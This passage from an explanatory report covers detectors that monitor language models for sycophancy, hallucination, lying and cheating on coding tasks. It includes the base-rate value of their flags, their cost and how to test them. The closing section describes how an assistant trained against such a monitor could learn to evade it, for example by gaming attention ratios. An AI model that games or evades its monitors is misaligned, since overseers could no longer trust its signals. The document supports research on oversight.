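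The main results for MONICA are mixed, and they are only indirect evidence about the monitor because they measure how well the whole system reduces sycophancy. On competition maths problems where the user suggested an answer, the three models answered correctly 44% of the time with MONICA, more than with any of four alternatives. But they also gave the user's wrong answer 14% of the time, again more than with any alternative.

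A third approach trains a model to answer questions about what influenced an answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can use the internal states that produced the assistant's answer. The researchers first trained it on questions about what the assistant would do and why it had responded as it did. They then rewarded it for predicting how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour, and checked each prediction by running the assistant on the edited prompt.

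The sycophancy test used moral dilemmas and asked the observer whether the assistant's conclusion would have been different if the user hadn't given an opinion. To get the true answer, the researchers asked the assistant 15 times without an opinion and five times with an opposing one. They labelled a case sycophantic if the assistant's neutral answer was stable and at least four of the five later answers adopted the user's view. This label records whether the opinion caused the answer, so it is much closer to the tenant's problem than a label for whether a document supports the answer.

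Across five evaluations, which also included lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 90.7 when it answered without reasoning first. An outside model that read the transcript scored 82.8, and asking the assistant itself scored 77.6. The observer's lead on sycophancy was among the largest. These results come from one model that wrote no visible reasoning, and the cheating test had only 40 items. The study also did not compare the observer with monitoring a model's written reasoning, which would be the obvious alternative for the cases Hu and colleagues studied.

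### What a flag is worth

An AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the value of a flag does. Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers are sycophantic, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound answers. In 10,000 conversations:

| | Sycophantic | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

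By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged answer is sycophantic is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.8}{0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.1}=0.14$$

When 2% of answers are sycophantic, six out of seven of the detector's flags are false alarms. In a balanced test set, where half the answers are sycophantic, 89% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right at the 2% rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6% without missing more sycophantic answers.

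A rate of 2% is realistic for some failures. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, one evaluation placed science questions next to a statement of harmful intent to see whether the assistant would give an answer it didn't otherwise give. It did so in 73 cases (1.8%) and answered consistently in the other 3,983. The researchers then tested the detectors on those 73 cases and 73 matched honest ones. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but the results are little help in estimating how many flags would be right in use.

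The detector in the example is better than most of the real ones. If scores for sound and faulty answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC would be about 93. Under the same assumption, weaker detectors with the same 10% of false alarms would do as follows:

| AUROC | Failures flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 (attention to the user's view, at its best) | 23% | 4% |
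| 69 (LEMON on unseen models) | 29% | 6% |
| 91 (the observer's average) | 72% | 13% |

The comparison is rough because LEMON's figure is for tokens and the others are for answers, but it shows that an AUROC of 69 is far too low for a usable alarm.

A flag that is right 14% of the time can still be useful. It raises the chance of finding a failure from one in 50 to one in seven, so an overseer could run the replacement test on only the 1,140 flagged conversations and skip the other 8,860. If that test confirmed 90% of the real failures among them and cleared 95% of the sound answers, 193 conversations would remain, of which 144 (75%) would be real failures. This calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Together, the tests would also miss 56 of the 200 failures. That may be acceptable for tracking how often an assistant is sycophantic,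 but not if any wrong notice period could make a tenant lose their home.

### Cost and access

Some of these monitors slow the model only slightly. On LLaMA-2-13B, LEMON added 6% to 8% to the time per token. The faster version added 2.6 milliseconds per token, of which the monitor itself took 0.3. Most of the rest was spent extracting the attention weights and updating the graph. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example, and the work per token grows with the length of the text, so the delay would be greater for a long lease.

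Attention weights are inconvenient to extract because modern software avoids storing them. Matys and colleagues point out that flash-attention, a widely used fast routine, doesn't make them available, so a monitor has to switch to a slower routine. They also limited their tests to 4,096 tokens because some models attend only to a sliding window of recent text and no longer have weights for the beginning of a long document.

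The methods that generate text take more compute. When the observer reasoned before answering, it wrote about 1,700 tokens per question on average. GLM-5.3, a much larger model used as the outside monitor, wrote about 6,000 per judgement on the harmful-intent questions. Both had an average AUROC of 82 in this mode, which for the observer was lower than its score without reasoning. The researchers suspect that the answer format caused the drop, because a single stated percentage is coarser than the probabilities behind a yes or no.

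An overseer who can't see inside a closed model can run its text through an open substitute, as Tang and colleagues did for Tokengeist. Ogasa and Arase chose this approach because some RAGTruth responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their detector still found many of the unsupported spans. A substitute's attention can therefore help predict which spans are unsupported, but it can't reflect the computation of the model that wrote the answer.

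Substitute models did poorly at identifying what had caused an answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained two larger outside models on the same data as the observer, and their average AUROCs were 68.4 and 64.7, far below the observer's 90.7. Any capable model can judge whether a lease supports an answer of 60 by comparing the two texts, but whether the assistant would have said 90 without the tenant's insistence depends on the assistant, and a substitute may well have reacted differently.

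### Testing the overseer

Tests of automatic interventions come closest to showing whether the signals improve decisions. In two studies, using the score improved what a program did. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used LEMON to stop a response once a hallucination seemed likely and deliver only the text before that point. They plotted the hallucination rate of the delivered text against the fraction of text delivered. The area under this curve, where lower is better, was 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probabilities. Hu and colleagues found that MONICA worked better than the same steering without the monitor.

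Neither study measured whether people make better decisions with the score, and neither did AggTruth, NeuroCogMap or the observer experiments. Good detection doesn't guarantee better decisions. A reviewer who sees a self share of 80% might commit the self-attribution fallacy and dismiss a sound answer, and one who has just cleared six false alarms might ignore the seventh alarm.

To test the score directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same conversations, show the score to only one group, and compare the failures they catch, the sound answers they reject and the time they take. Because the base rate is low, this would require many conversations. At a rate of 2%, 500 conversations contain about ten failures, so if one reviewer catches eight with the score and another catches six without it, the difference could easily be luck. Adding failures to the sample would reduce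 the number of conversations needed, but reviewers who expect a failure in every second conversation probably read more suspiciously than they would at work.

### Training against the signal

If a developer trains an assistant until an alarm stops, the assistant may have improved, or it may have learned to fail without setting off the alarm. Attention ratios look easy to raise without making the answer rely more on the context. A model could place more weight on lease tokens with very short value vectors, which would raise its lookback ratio and leave its answer almost unchanged. A self share would fall if the assistant wrote fewer words before the number.

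The detector studies don't settle how likely this is, because LEMON, AggTruth, NeuroCogMap and MONICA all leave the monitored model's weights unchanged. Observer training did change the assistant, and afterwards every other monitoring method worked better on average. Asking the assistant directly improved most, from 77.6 to 89.2. But that training rewarded accurate reports, not looking innocent. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

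Training against behavioural measures gives some idea of what to expect. In the experiments by Xu, Zhao and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, the trained behaviour usually improved while a related one often stalled or got worse, and the researchers noticed only because they had measured both. A developer who trains an assistant to stop giving in to "I'm sure it's 90" would likewise need to leave the signed amendment case out of training, then test whether the assistant still accepts the amendment.
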